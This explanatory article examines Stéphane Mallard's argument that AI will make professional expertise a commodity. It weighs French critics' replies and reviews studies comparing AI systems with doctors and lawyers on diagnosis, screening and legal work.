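# Stéphane Mallard's claim that AI will outperform doctors, lawyers and other experts

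## Mallard's argument that expertise is losing its value

Stéphane Mallard, a French entrepreneur and public speaker, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will make the knowledge of doctors, lawyers and other professionals cheap. Clients pay them for expertise, the specialised knowledge and judgement that take long training and practice to build. Mallard expects AI to turn expertise into a commodity, a good so widely available and so similar across sellers that they can compete only on price. Professionals would then have to win clients through empathy and attention. Mallard made this case in his 2018 book *Disruption*, titled after his word for technology overturning established firms, jobs and habits.

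Mallard learned to code at twelve, studied economics at the Université du Québec à Montréal and earned a master's degree at Sciences Po, a Paris university for the social sciences. He then worked on digital transformation for consulting, financial and technology firms, according to A-Speakers' *Stéphane Mallard*, a booking agency's profile for event organisers. In 2018 he launched his company, Casual Shake, and he gives talks to firms, schools and the general public in Europe and the United States. Réseau Entreprendre, a network that supports business founders, had him address 300 people at an anniversary evening in Toulouse, and DN-Africa's *Stéphane Mallard announced the opportunities offered by the digital revolution* (2023) put his total at more than 600 talks. The book is still on sale in a July 2019 edition, according to *Stéphane Mallard*, the page about him on the website of his publisher,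 Dunod.

In the subtitle of *Disruption*, Mallard announces the end of salaried employment (*salariat*), meaning work under a contract with an employer, the normal status of French workers. He thinks this end is inevitable, according to *« Libération » et « fin » du salariat* (Mariscal, 2019), a critical study of management writing. He returned to the subject on 17 May 2023, when he spoke under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into Uber, the ride-hailing company. By then ChatGPT had made language models widely known. These are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions and carry out tasks in words. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (2023), records his argument about expertise in his own words.

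### How expertise becomes a commodity

Mallard treats expertise as a way of processing information, which a professional acquires by studying and then sells to one client after another. He told the Assemblée nationale that the internet had made knowledge a commodity and that algorithms would do the same to expertise. The difference matters because anyone can look up the symptoms of a disease, but a patient still pays a doctor to decide which disease it is. Mallard thinks that decision is also information processing, and that a machine can learn to do it.

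Mallard argues that professionals will train algorithms and so "transfer their knowledge and expertise", in the words of A-Speakers, and that expertise "will become a commodity in business" as a result. Presumably, this is because a skill is scarce when only a few thousand people have it and each can attend to one client at a time. Software with the same skill can serve any number of clients at once, and each extra consultation costs almost nothing.

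At the hearing, Mallard described a much broader kind of training, in which everybody works for the algorithms without pay because phones, satellite navigation and banking apps send their users' smallest actions back to the platforms. He was answering Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at Télécom Paris, who had told the inquiry about workers in poor countries, paid a median of two dollars an hour, who outline vehicles and traffic lights in images so that driverless cars can learn to recognise them. Neither kind of data shows much about how a barrister makes judgements. For Mallard's argument to apply to the professions, the people who build the systems would need diagnoses, drafts and corrections made by professionals. Mallard did not explain to the inquiry why professionals would hand these over, beyond remarking that companies want to speed the process up.

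Mallard uses the example of a patient who spends one euro at the doctor's. He assigns roughly 70 cents to medical expertise, which repays years of study and knowledge, 20 cents to the human relationship, which reassures the patient, and 10 cents to the doctor's legal right to prescribe drugs. In his example, AI removes the 70 cents for expertise and diagnosis, so the price of the consultation falls to 30 cents.

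Mallard offered these figures as an illustration ("one can imagine", he began) and cited no data for them. They do make his claim precise, and they have an implication he didn't mention. The human relationship grows from a fifth of the price to two thirds, but the patient still pays only 20 cents for it. To keep charging a euro, a doctor would have to get 90 cents for it. The example therefore supports the idea that empathy will make up most of what a doctor has left to sell, but gives no reason to expect that empathy will sell for more.

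Mallard told the inquiry that the doctor's service would become a commodity, as the driver's had. Only the very rich once had a chauffeur, and now an Uber ride costs little. His own account of Uber fits the comparison poorly, because software that had absorbed the driver's skill plays little part in it. He called the company's technology very ordinary and said that Uber had subsidised rides in its early days. Poor earnings, he added, had since pushed drivers out of Paris or over to other platforms, and a ride had become almost impossible to find. He was also using "commodity" loosely, for anything easy and cheap. In the stricter sense a commodity has interchangeable sellers, and medicine would fit that description if every doctor relied on the same system and therefore gave the same diagnosis.

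### Assistants that choose, and what is left to compete on

Clients still have to choose whom to hire when expertise is cheap. Mallard expects them to leave that choice to an intelligent assistant, an AI that acts on a person's behalf. On page 87 of the book, as Mariscal quotes it, he writes that firms will have to fight "by all means" to exist in the eyes of a client's assistant and to keep its trust. In his account, the assistant ends the relationship with a firm that disappoints, and a firm that loses the relationship disappears. A-Speakers lists among his talks the related theme that consumers will have their own AI to protect them from the AI that companies use in marketing, and that marketing may lose some of its effect.

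Clients have always found it hard to judge expert work because doing so takes some of the expertise they lack, so they have relied on diplomas, titles and recommendations. An assistant that could compare results would weaken all of these signals. Mallard also expects algorithms to make workers' performance directly measurable, as Mariscal notes from page 6.

In Mallard's account, professionals will still be valued for how they treat people. The table of contents on Dunod's *Disruption* page lists a chapter called "La connaissance et l'expertise balayées par l'empathie et l'attention" (knowledge and expertise swept away by empathy and attention). This is hard to reconcile with his assistants. Software that picks a lawyer by comparing measurable results will favor a kind one only if clients report kindness and the software gives it weight. Mallard therefore has to make a further assumption,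 that clients will delegate the choice of provider and still choose for warmth. That is possible, since a client could tell the assistant to look for a patient doctor.

He also gave the inquiry a second answer about where value goes. He said that very high added value comes from connecting pieces of information, as in making a scientific discovery or finding a new drug, and that biotechnology and computing, especially AI, now create most of it. He regards everything else as a commodity. Together with the consultation whose price falls to 30 cents, this suggests that whoever controls the data and the algorithms will make the large profits, while individual professionals can fall back on empathy. This is compatible with his first answer, but it is much less encouraging for professionals than the chapter title.

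### Why long training offers no shelter

People have long expected machines to threaten unskilled work first. Earlier automation replaced physical labour, then routine tasks that programmers could write down as rules, so the usual advice was to study for longer and move into work that nobody could reduce to rules. Mallard rejects the premise that such work is safe. He told the Assemblée nationale that AI consists of algorithms that gradually become intelligent, rather than more powerful computers automating processes. If a system can learn a skill from examples, nobody has to write the rules down, and the years a professional spent learning that skill are no longer a barrier to automating it. Those years may even make the profession a more attractive target, because replacing an expensive skill saves more money.

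On page 84 of the book, according to Mariscal, Mallard names lawyers, doctors, university teachers and even company heads as highly qualified professionals whose work he expects AI to affect. At the hearing he added his own occupation and that of the deputies he was addressing. He said that in the future AI would suggest outlines of public policy for reaching the goals a politician had set. The politician would still choose the goals, but AI would work out how to reach them, which is roughly what Mallard thinks happens to professionals in general.

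Mallard claims in his book that AI will reach the most qualified jobs as well as the unqualified ones. Antoine Foucher went further in a discussion on Le Nouvel Esprit public, calling AI the first industrial revolution to hit white-collar workers and the most qualified jobs first. He thought this was one of the few points about AI on which people agree. He was much less sure how large the change would be, and warned that AI may turn out not to be an industrial revolution at all.

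### From cheap expertise to the end of salaried employment

Mallard's larger prediction rests on an argument about costs that he takes from the economist Ronald Coase. A firm can hire and coordinate employees, or it can negotiate with an independent worker for each job. On this account, salaried employment spread because coordinating employees cost less than all that negotiating. Mallard told the Assemblée nationale that digital technology, and AI even more, is reversing this, because platforms make clients easy to find and professional tools are within anyone's reach. The most competent workers can therefore leave, bill the firm directly and keep the margin that it used to earn on them. He said that large luxury-goods companies, which he did not name, had stopped recruiting project managers and marketing staff and used only freelancers, because they could get the best people no other way.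 In the future he describes, an algorithm offers each worker jobs every morning, perhaps one of two hours and another of three years, and independents gather in swarms to build an aeroplane or make a luxury object. Mariscal reports that the book calls this "micro-intérim digital", or digital temping by the task, and says that being an employee will become "synonymous with incompetence". Cheap expertise supports the prediction because it extends the change to the qualified jobs where a permanent post once looked safest, and because it gives one person, working alone, abilities that used to take a department.

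The two predictions also seem to conflict. The freelancers Mallard describes are highly qualified people who sell top-of-the-range services and can set their own prices because their competence is scarce. Yet he told the same hearing that the human way of processing information would have no economic value. If that is right, it is hard to see why clients would pay a brilliant independent financial analyst. Both predictions might hold if the best people leave their firms now, while their skill still commands a price, and the price falls later. They might also hold if competence comes to mean something else, such as reputation or a gift for handling clients. Mallard proposed neither explanation at the hearing. Anyone who accepts his forecast about expertise has less reason to accept the one about freelancers, at least for work in which clients are mostly buying expertise.

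### A strong version and a mild one

Mallard's claim has a strong and a mild version. In the strong version, found in the chapter title and the medical example, expertise loses all its economic value. The A-Speakers text that calls expertise a future commodity also contains the mild version, in which being good at being human will become "as important as being a reliable trained professional". That text is advertising, written in the third person to sell talks to companies, so it is weaker evidence of his considered view than the transcript. The difference between the two versions still matters because they describe different labour markets.

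In the mild version, a doctor with excellent training and a cold manner loses patients to colleagues who are just as well trained and kinder. Doctors still need their training, and AI may only help them with tasks they still perform. In the strong version, she can lose patients to a kind person with little medical training and a good AI system, which requires AI to do the task in her place. Few people would dispute the mild version, and patients might have agreed with it long before AI existed, but it is the strong version that would upend the professions.

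Parts of the argument can be tested. Mallard himself gave a standard for performance when he told the Assemblée nationale that people will one day board aircraft flown by an AI whose workings nobody can explain, and that what will count is checking that the algorithm is statistically better than a human. Researchers can run the same check on diagnoses or contracts by giving professionals and AI systems the same cases and comparing the results. They can also test whether people accept reassurance from a machine. The medical example assumes that they will not, since it leaves the 20 cents for the human relationship unchanged.

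Other parts of the argument are hard to test. The book's slogan, "Tout est disruptable et tout doit être disrupté" (everything can be disrupted and everything must be), is compatible with any outcome. Mallard also gave the inquiry no dates, only "tomorrow" and "the future". Casilli observed that he and Mallard used the same concepts, but that Mallard put them in the future tense. A forecast with no deadline cannot be proved wrong, though one can ask whether events are moving in its direction.

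The fall in price is the part of Mallard's argument most easily mistaken for a claim about performance. It would show up in fees, earnings and the number of people in practice, but none of these has to change when an algorithm outperforms the experts. For example, Mallard counts the 10 cents for the right to prescribe as a small item that survives, but patients cannot buy that item separately, and where only doctors may sign prescriptions, they can keep charging for the whole consultation.

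## The case that the professions will last

Most of the French writers who doubt Mallard's forecast accept that AI will take over some expert work, but they dispute that this would leave professionals with only kindness to sell.

### Jobs and tasks

Olivier Ezratty, a French technology writer, reviewed five years of employment forecasts in *Les fumeuses prévisions sur le futur de l’emploi et l’IA* (2018), published on his blog Opinions Libres, and complained that many of them confused jobs with tasks. A job is made up of tasks, such as reading a scan or drafting a clause, and AI can automate some of them without automating the job. In his example, image-reading software helps a cancer specialist, but she still has to put together what is known about the patient, manage the treatments and keep up the relationship over the years.

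Forecasts of job losses vary widely depending on whether researchers assess whole occupations or individual tasks. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford scored whole occupations and concluded that computers threatened 47% of American jobs. In 2016 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adapted their method to assess individual tasks and estimated 9% for its members. Frey and Osborne had also put much of health care among the occupations at least risk, so their higher estimate does little to support Mallard's claim about doctors.

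Automating half of a job need not remove half of the jobs, because the amount of work can change too. Take an invented example in which 100 lawyers handle 2,000 cases a year at 80 hours each. That makes 160,000 hours of work, or 1,600 hours per lawyer. AI then halves the time per case to 40 hours. If the number of cases stays the same, 50 lawyers can do the work. If lower fees bring in 20% more cases, the 2,400 cases take 96,000 hours, which needs 60 lawyers. If cases double to 4,000, they take 160,000 hours again and all 100 lawyers are still needed. In general:

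lawyers needed = 100 × (new hours per case ÷ old hours) × (new number of cases ÷ old number)

Ezratty thought medicine had room for this kind of growth because the world is short of doctors, including ophthalmologists and cardiologists. Law may have room as well. Milburn (2019), in *L'avocat et l'algorithme*, cites the English legal scholar Richard Susskind, who expects online services to reach people who now give up on legal help because it looks too complicated, slow or expensive.

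Mallard has a good reply based on the same formula. If AI cuts the hours per case by 90%, cases must grow tenfold to keep 100 lawyers busy, and if it cuts them by 99%, a hundredfold. Lower prices are unlikely to increase the number of divorces that much. New clients may also use the software without hiring a lawyer. And the formula leaves out pay, so all 100 lawyers could stay in work at a much lower hourly rate, which would still fit Mallard's prediction about price.

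Mallard could also question which tasks are left for people. Combining the information about a patient is information processing in his sense of the term, so he would expect AI to learn that next. The task argument is strong while AI does part of a case and people do the rest, but it gives no reason to expect that division to stay the same.

Ezratty also argued that a job can disappear within five years only if the technology to replace it already exists, and that many technologies take 10 to 15 years to spread around the world. This was a good reason to discount Mallard's book in 2018. It is a weaker reason now that language models are in wide use, but it still counts against a sudden collapse of the professions.

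### What professionals do besides knowing things

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a French AI researcher, told Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, that it makes little sense to say AI will replace them. He argued that medical tools are only meaningful within a human organisation that has a need and a way of working. Laboratory machines will automate more and more analyses, but some of these machines will be faster than people while working with less precision and discernment. Somebody therefore has to decide how much weight to give a result when making a decision about a patient.

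Ganascia then asked whether the machine's advice would bind the doctor. If a doctor who departs from it risks prosecution or a claim from an insurer, she no longer carries responsibility in the old sense. She may also lose her skills and end up only carrying out the machine's decisions. Ganascia didn't expect this to happen, and thought AI would mostly help doctors search the medical literature. But the doctor he worries about resembles the one Mallard predicts. Mallard can accept that tools need an organisation but argue that hospitals can reorganise around better tools. Ganascia's remark about precision is a claim about performance, so later machines could make it false.

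Milburn, a sociologist at the Université Rennes 2, makes a more specific case for lawyers, arguing that much of their skill is relational. The public associates them with speeches in court and legal documents, and he says lawyers themselves overlook their relational ability because law schools don't teach it as a skill. Part of it is knowing the local courts. Besides the law, a lawyer learns how particular judges tend to react and what opposing colleagues are likely to do.

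Milburn also discusses lawyers' work with clients. He cites research by Austin Sarat and William Felstiner on American divorce lawyers, who use the time between appointments to persuade clients to make demands that the other side and the court might accept. His own research on criminal defence found lawyers preparing defendants for a hearing through questions and answers that resemble role-play. The lawyer leads the client towards an attitude and a way of telling the story that will serve him best, without dictating a version of events, and this work involves little law.

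This argument is better than a general appeal to human warmth, and it challenges Mallard's division of a doctor's fee between expertise and the relationship. The divorce lawyer can talk a client down because she knows what the court will accept. If the two skills only work together, nobody can price them separately. Mallard would have to argue that a tactful person with an AI system could do the same, which seems plausible for a simple divorce but less so for a murder trial.

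The courtroom knowledge looks more exposed to AI. Lawyers use it to predict decisions, and Milburn mentions an experiment in which an algorithm reached the same result as a European court in a large majority of cases. He also expects AI to affect routine research and drafting, the basis of most lawyers' work, and concedes that very narrow specialisation protects only a minority. He adds that trade unions, insurers and advice associations could use the software on behalf of their members, and that union representatives are already allowed to defend workers in French employment tribunals. He advises lawyers to recognise and promote the non-legal part of their skill or risk the "economic disqualification" of their expertise, which is nearly the same advice Mallard gives professionals.

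### Licences and liability

In the strong version of Mallard's claim, a kind person with good software and little medical training takes over the doctor's patients. In France that person would be committing a crime. The Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins, the French doctors' professional body, quotes the rule in its commentary *Article 30 (article R.4127-30 du code de la santé publique)*. Anyone without the required qualification who habitually takes part in diagnosis or treatment practises medicine illegally, whether by physical acts, by spoken or written consultations or by any other means. The penalty is two years in prison and a fine of €30,000. Working under a doctor's supervision is no defence, and the doctor who allows it becomes an accomplice. There are exceptions, among them midwives and nurses who assist a doctor.

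Article 54 of a law of 31 December 1971 is the main rule on who may give legal advice. The justice minister explained it in April 2025 in a written reply to a deputy, published by the Assemblée nationale as *Inscription d'une définition de la consultation juridique dans la loi*. Lawyers, notaries and other regulated legal professions may give legal consultations. Accountants may give them only within the field of their main activity, and associations need official approval. Online platforms may not give them, and unauthorised practice is a criminal offence.

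The boundary is less firm than this suggests. No statute defines a legal consultation. The definition comes from court rulings, and the minister declined to write one into the law. He acknowledged that legal technology firms might get round the ban by calling their product help, information or assistance. An older ministerial reply, also published by the Assemblée nationale, distinguishes information about the state of the law from a consultation, which helps the client reach a decision. It adds that the ban applies to advice given habitually and for payment. A free chatbot that explains the rules on dismissal and leaves the user to draw the conclusion may well be permitted.

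In a December 2024 report, the French Sénat insisted that nobody should equate generative AI with a legal consultation. In the summary, it cited the models' inherent limits and the value of human expertise in setting aside the fear that people would use AI to handle their own legal affairs. That judgement is now two years old, a long time given how quickly these systems change.

Licensing also lets clients know whom to hold responsible. The young lawyers of FNUJA made this point in a congress motion, *Le périmètre de la consultation juridique à l'épreuve de l'IA* (2025), saying that lawyers do more than supply information because they take personal responsibility and consider the particular client. The Paris bar has since adopted a model AI charter that covers professional secrecy and human control, but it isn't binding, according to Boero's *Les avocats ont désormais leur charte IA à Paris*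 (2026). Liability favours the professions as long as ignoring AI's advice is the safe choice for professionals. If AI proves more accurate, courts might start to blame doctors who overrule it.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including certain AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in an annex. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them.

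This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. AI medical devices fall under the later date, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The regulation also allows the European Commission to limit some duties, potentially including oversight, where product law already protects people equally well. Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to be a doctor or a lawyer, and one person could perhaps oversee a system that does the work of fifty.

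Mallard could reply that laws change. In an earlier article, *Les disruptions numériques dans les professions libérales* (Opinions Libres, 2016), Ezratty wrote that regulation and limits on entry generally protected the professions, but that legal resistance might not hold for very long, and gave the example of taxis facing ride-hailing firms. Professional bodies may also loosen the rules themselves. In Quebec, a law faculty, a regional bar and specialist lawyers have criticised the bar over an AI project that touches on reserved work, according to Fleury's *IA : le Barreau sous le feu des critiques* (2026). Even so, a rule that lasts another twenty years would cover much of a professional's working life.

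### Whether the outcome is inevitable

If parliaments can keep or repeal such rules, the future of the professions is partly a political choice. Mariscal accuses Mallard of hiding that choice. Mariscal studied about fifty management and communication handbooks published between 1981 and 2011. He found that they regularly presented first computers and later the internet as inevitable, and dismissed people who resisted as conservative or afraid of technology. He reads *Disruption* as a more radical book in the same tradition. In it, Mallard says that employees are attached to their status because they love comfort.

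Mariscal also rejects the promise that freelancing brings freedom. An employee has a boss, but labour law and collective bargaining limit what the boss can demand. A worker who gets each job through a platform has an algorithm measuring their performance, depends on the market for every day's income and has no colleagues to bargain with. Mariscal calls this a move from an employee's subordination to "total" subordination. Mallard could answer that the freelancers he describes left their employers willingly and earn more, which may be true of people with rare skills but is a poor answer for other workers.

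Mariscal questions whether the outcome is desirable and whether it has to happen. His criticism does not weaken the claim about performance, since AI could diagnose better than any doctor even in a country that kept every doctor in a salaried post. He concedes that salaried employment may end soon.

### Two views in between

Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and essayist, agreed with Mallard about some doctors but not others. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin after France launched its health data platform, he predicted that AI would soon outdo the leading professors of radiology. He expected general practitioners to survive and specialists probably not to, because generalists work across the whole of medicine, which the AI of the time could not do. He wanted 50,000 highly trained and well-paid coordinating doctors, each with ten paramedical staff who had three years of higher education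 and training in empathy. Ezratty counted 325,870 doctors in France in 2016, so Alexandre's plan would keep fewer than one in six.

In this plan, people are still paid to provide empathy, but most of them cost less than a doctor. That outcome is less comfortable than Mallard's, but it fits the prices in his own example better.

Alexandre's exception for generalists depended on a weakness of AI that general-purpose language models have greatly reduced. In November 2026 he told an interviewer that AI was disrupting every occupation, including the most sophisticated, that it already treated patients better than doctors in some fields, and that in 2027 it would surpass nearly all humans in intelligence. This brought him closer to Mallard's view of AI's performance, but he still thought AI should not take decisions without human authorisation.

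Richard Susskind and his son Daniel reached a conclusion like Mallard's three years before him, in *The Future of the Professions* (2015). Milburn reports that they examined medicine, architecture, journalism, higher education, accountancy and the priesthood, and warned that all could suffer badly unless their members rethought how they work. Richard Susskind had already broken legal advice down into about ten functions that automation would affect, among them drafting documents, advising online and settling disputes. He used this method to show how much of a job could be automated, whereas Ezratty uses it to show how much will remain. Susskind also expected lawyers to use the new tools and more people to get legal help. His breakdown gives his forecast a firmer basis than Mallard's single consultation, because a reader can check it one function at a time.

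Evidence can settle two of these disagreements. The first is whether AI diagnoses, advises and drafts better than professionals. The second is whether, where AI does perform better, fees, earnings and the number of professionals will fall, as Mallard expects, or whether extra demand, the tasks left to professionals and licensing rules will hold them up.

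## Does AI do expert work better than experts?

When Mallard published *Disruption* in 2018, the most famous medical AI was probably IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments. Researchers mostly tested it by counting how often it agreed with a hospital's panel of specialists. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) reported 93% agreement on 638 breast cancers at a hospital in Bengaluru. Some of the researchers worked for IBM, and they counted a case as agreement if Watson rated the panel's choice either "recommended" or "for consideration". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies and found 82% agreement when both ratings counted, but only 53% when "recommended" alone did. Neither figure could have shown that Watson was better than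 the doctors, because a case where Watson was right and the panel wrong would have counted as a disagreement. IBM had shelved the product by mid-2021, according to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021). A related project at a Houston cancer centre had already failed after four years and $62 million, partly because Watson had trouble interpreting doctors' notes.

A more direct contest took place in law in 2018, when LawGeex, a start-up, tested its contract software against 20 experienced American lawyers on five non-disclosure agreements. The software scored 94% for accuracy in 26 seconds, while the lawyers averaged 85% and took 92 minutes, according to Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers*. The World Economic Forum's *This AI outperformed 20 corporate lawyers at legal work* (2018) reported that the best lawyer equalled the software, but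 Legal Futures reported that the best did better. The result is evidence for Mallard's view, but it came from the company selling the software and covered one short, standard type of contract.

### Screening and diagnosis

The strongest evidence in medicine now comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, so that differences in results could be attributed to the screening method. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, AI decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and helped them spot cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Slightly fewer cancers were found between screenings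 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show how well AI reads scans alone. It is mainly evidence that AI can assist radiologists, although AI also replaced the second radiologist on scans it sent to only one radiologist.

Other studies test AI and doctors separately on the same cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks them for their difficulty. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full file answers, but reveals only what a real examination or test would have shown. Another model then marks the final diagnosis against the published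 one, using criteria that doctors wrote. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors, including one whose job is to argue against the leading diagnosis. The system solved 80% of the cases, at an estimated cost of $2,396 per case for tests and visits. Twenty-one British and American doctors, who attempted only the 56 most recent cases, solved 20% on average at $2,963 per case, and the best doctor solved 41%.

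These conditions put the doctors at a disadvantage. All were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and they were not allowed to look anything up because the answers are online. In the version published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft's researchers tested doctors who could consult references. These doctors solved about 36% of the cases and the system about 83%, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) also reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. References seem to help a good deal, but they close only a small part of the gap.

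In one of the cases, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone investigated a nerve disorder and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

A family doctor might see one such patient in a career. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their cases involved a healthy person or a trivial complaint, so they couldn't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. They also ask whether the system should be compared with one doctor or a hospital team. Nobody has yet run the test against specialists in their own fields.

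In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), another group tested a language model on more ordinary patients, selected at random from a Boston emergency room. The researchers compared the model with board-certified doctors at triage, the first examination and admission. Both worked from the electronic records available at the time. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and the doctors in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, stressed in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the model had handled the "messy real-world data" of an emergency department, the kind of data Watson had failed with in Houston.

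*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a critique of this kind of research, calls the comparisons scientifically invalid because text-only tests make doctors compete on the AI's "home turf". Somebody did have to look at the patient and write down the right things before the model could reason about them. But doctors also work from colleagues' notes every day, so the result still supports the narrower claim that the model was better than doctors at reasoning from a written record.

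Google's AMIE, a language model that interviews patients by text, has to collect the facts itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had it talk to 100 patients at a Boston clinic up to five days before their appointments. A doctor watched in case of danger but never had to step in. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE and the clinic's staff about equally on diagnosis and on the safety of treatment, but rated the staff higher on practicality and cost.

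The clinic left out emergencies, pregnancies and mental health problems. The staff had the advantage of meeting the patient and of receiving AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses beforehand, so nobody knows how they would have scored without that information. AMIE still matched them, using a version of Gemini that Google has since replaced with much stronger ones.

### When people have to use the advice

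A good answer from a machine helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks clinicians' notes during a visit and interrupts them when it finds a serious problem. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent doctors. The researchers did not detect a significant difference in how patients felt afterwards. The study team came largely from Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

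*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), reports a follow-up randomized trial of 9,691 patients. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had AI. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored AI but was still compatible with no effect. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that any benefit from better plans would have been hard to detect.

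In the same trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice in full only 20% of the time, and the experts considered their decision whether to follow it justified in 28% of cases. This suggests that care can fall short of the advice a tool gives. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and no medical degree, so the trial provides little evidence about how AI compares with doctors.

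Members of the public benefited even less from AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Given the scenarios directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than a control group who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

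Part of the loss came from users' first messages, which left out important information in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but they also made wrong suggestions, and users often chose badly among them. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

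This study comes closest to testing the person in the strong version of Mallard's claim, who has good software and little medical training. It isn't a very close test, because the participants had no practice at interviewing patients and the models, which included GPT-4o, are well over two years old. Newer models may ask better questions. However, a model's score on medical exam questions hardly predicted how well people did with it, so a better exam score doesn't guarantee that the problem has gone away.

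### Documents for lawyers, bankers and consultants

There is rarely one correct way to write a contract or a business plan, so somebody has to judge its quality. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of work in 44 occupations, experts in each occupation compare a professional's document with an AI's without knowing which is which, then choose the better one or call a tie. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, based the tasks on the work of professionals with 14 years' experience on average, and concluded that the best models were "approaching industry experts" in quality. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of the comparisons, and models have improved a good deal since.

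Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training material for AI developers, uses checklists instead. Professionals list what a good answer must contain, and graders check each point. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 cases from investment banking, consulting, corporate law and primary care. The best model, GPT-5, scored 67.0%. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, January 2026) set 480 longer tasks in which the AI had to navigate files and applications, as a junior banker or lawyer would. The top model completed only 24.0% at the first attempt.

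AI could match most professionals in one test and fail three quarters of the tasks in another because the tests measure different things. According to *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, GDPval emphasises the quality of a finished product, while APEX-Agents requires sustained work under strict completion criteria. If a model drafts an excellent contract but gets one required date wrong, a grader might still prefer it to a lawyer's version, but it would fail a checklist that requires every point. Mercor's more recent *APEX-Accounting* (2026), made with the finance company Ramp, is more forgiving because it scores nine leading models by the average share of criteria they meet. Checklist scores also don't compare AI with professionals, so the 24% shows that the AI of early 2026 was unreliable at long assignments, but not that bankers would have got them all right.

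A few studies have compared AI directly with people on legal work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which 127 law students did six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with none. AI made them faster and improved the quality of most of the work. Work done with one tool, OpenAI's o1-preview, also contained more invented material, but work done with the other, which searched a legal database, did not. In February 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared legal software with practising lawyers. On four of seven tasks, including summarising documents, at least one product beat the lawyers, but the lawyers were better at marking up contracts and at research in company filings. In a second Vals report on legal research that October, every AI product outscored the lawyers.

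These tests begin after somebody has defined the task and collected the papers. In practice, a client may not know what to ask for, may leave out an embarrassing fact, or may want something no court will grant. Milburn's divorce lawyers spend much of their time dealing with such problems. The tests above don't measure that work, and nobody in a benchmark is accountable for the advice.

### Invented citations and guesses

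An average score can also hide the type of mistake a system makes. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had collected hundreds of decisions worldwide in which courts dealt with invented citations or similar errors. Weak lawyers misread judgments, but they rarely invent cases with parties and docket numbers, so a reader used to human mistakes may not think to check whether a cited case exists.

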